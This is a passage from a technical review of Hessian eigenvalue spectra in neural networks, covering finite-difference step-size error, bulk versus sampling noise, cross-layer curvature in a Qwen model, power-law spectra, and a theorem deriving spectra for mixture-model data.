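Granziol and Juarev also found that numerical error can make a spectrum appear to agree with a random baseline. They computed each product Hv by moving the weights a small distance ε along v in both directions and taking the difference between the two gradients. For the language model Pythia-160M, the spectrum had clear outliers when ε was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻², they no longer stood apart and the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix. If ε is too small, the two gradients are nearly equal and rounding errors dominate their difference. If ε is too large, the method averages the curvature over a long stretch of the loss surface. Researchers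 should therefore recompute the spectrum with several values of ε before concluding that a Hessian has no structure.

Granziol and Juarev used thirty times as much text with the same model, and the spectrum hardly changed. If most of the bulk were sampling noise, its width should have shrunk by a factor of about √30 ≈ 5.5. At these data sizes, the bulk seems to belong mainly to the true Hessian, which the batch-noise model takes as input and so does not explain.

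Computing the Hessian one layer at a time would take less computation, but it omits the terms that link different layers, which make up most of the matrix. Granziol and Juarev multiplied the Hessian of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model with 28 layers by random vectors, with and without these terms. The products had an average cosine similarity of 0.31, compared with about 0.19 expected for a matrix with no layer structure. A baseline fitted to each layer's own block would therefore leave out most of the curvature that a random change to the weights encounters.

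Other recent work does not model the spectrum as a noise bulk with a few spikes. Granziol and Juarev cite a 2025 study by Qian-Yuan Tang and colleagues that reports power-law Hessian spectra in image classifiers and in language models with under a billion parameters. Such spectra raise the same problems as heavy-tailed weight matrices. Ameli and colleagues use free decompression to extrapolate Hessian spectra from submatrices, which requires its own condition of asymptotic freeness.

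*Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* (2025) derives the baseline instead of assuming one. For data drawn from a mixture of classes, it proves that a small table of summary statistics determines the bulk and the outliers of each diagonal block of the Hessian. It then tracks these statistics through stochastic gradient descent to predict how the spectrum changes during training. A departure from this predicted spectrum would be easier to interpret than a departure from a semicircle, because the prediction already includes the effects of training and of the classes. So far, the theorem covers only these artificial mixtures.
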